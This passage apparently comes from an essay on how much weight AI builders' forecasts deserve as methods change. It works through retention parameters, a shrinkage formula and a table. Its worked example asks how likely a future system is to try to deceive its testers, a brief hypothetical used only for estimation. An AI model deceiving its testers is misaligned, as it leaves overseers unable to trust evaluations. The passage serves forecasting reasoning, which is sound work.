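The discount on the claim about next year's model is small at any of these rates, and the ordinary aging of the builder's knowledge matters more. If a fifth of that knowledge concerns quirks of current models and half of that fifth goes out of date within a year, the middle figure drops from 0.93 to about 0.84. The claim about the training failure then deserves slightly more weight at ten years than the claim about programming does at one.

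The weight on the distant system depends heavily on guesses about *h* and *s*. Lowering *h* from 0.1 to 0.07 raises the weight from 0.43 to 0.55. Lowering *s* from 0.9 to 0.5, for a builder whose reasons also draw on older reinforcement learning, raises it to 0.68. Two careful people could easily differ by that much about *s*, so they can't settle an argument with the formula, but they can use it to find which number they disagree about.

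Retention also isn't the whole weight, since some builders forecast badly even about systems they know well. Let *a* be the weight a builder's opinion would deserve if methods never changed, and *r* the retention. A simple way to combine the builder's estimate with a starting estimate from elsewhere is

final estimate = starting estimate + a × r × (builder's estimate − starting estimate)

Suppose we initially estimate a 20% chance that the system ten years away will try to deceive its testers, and *a* is 0.8. An alarmed builder puts the chance at 70% and a reassuring one at 2%.

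| | h = 0.07 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After hearing the alarmed builder | 42% | 37% | 28% |
| After hearing the reassuring builder | 12% | 14% | 17% |

Faster shifts pull both answers back towards 20%, so anyone who cites past displacement to lower the alarmed builder's figure also has to raise the reassuring builder's. The starting estimate matters more as the discount grows. If it is 5% instead of 20%, and *h* is 0.1, the alarmed builder's 70% leads to 27% instead of 37%. For a kind of system that nobody has built, the starting estimate may be little more than a guess.
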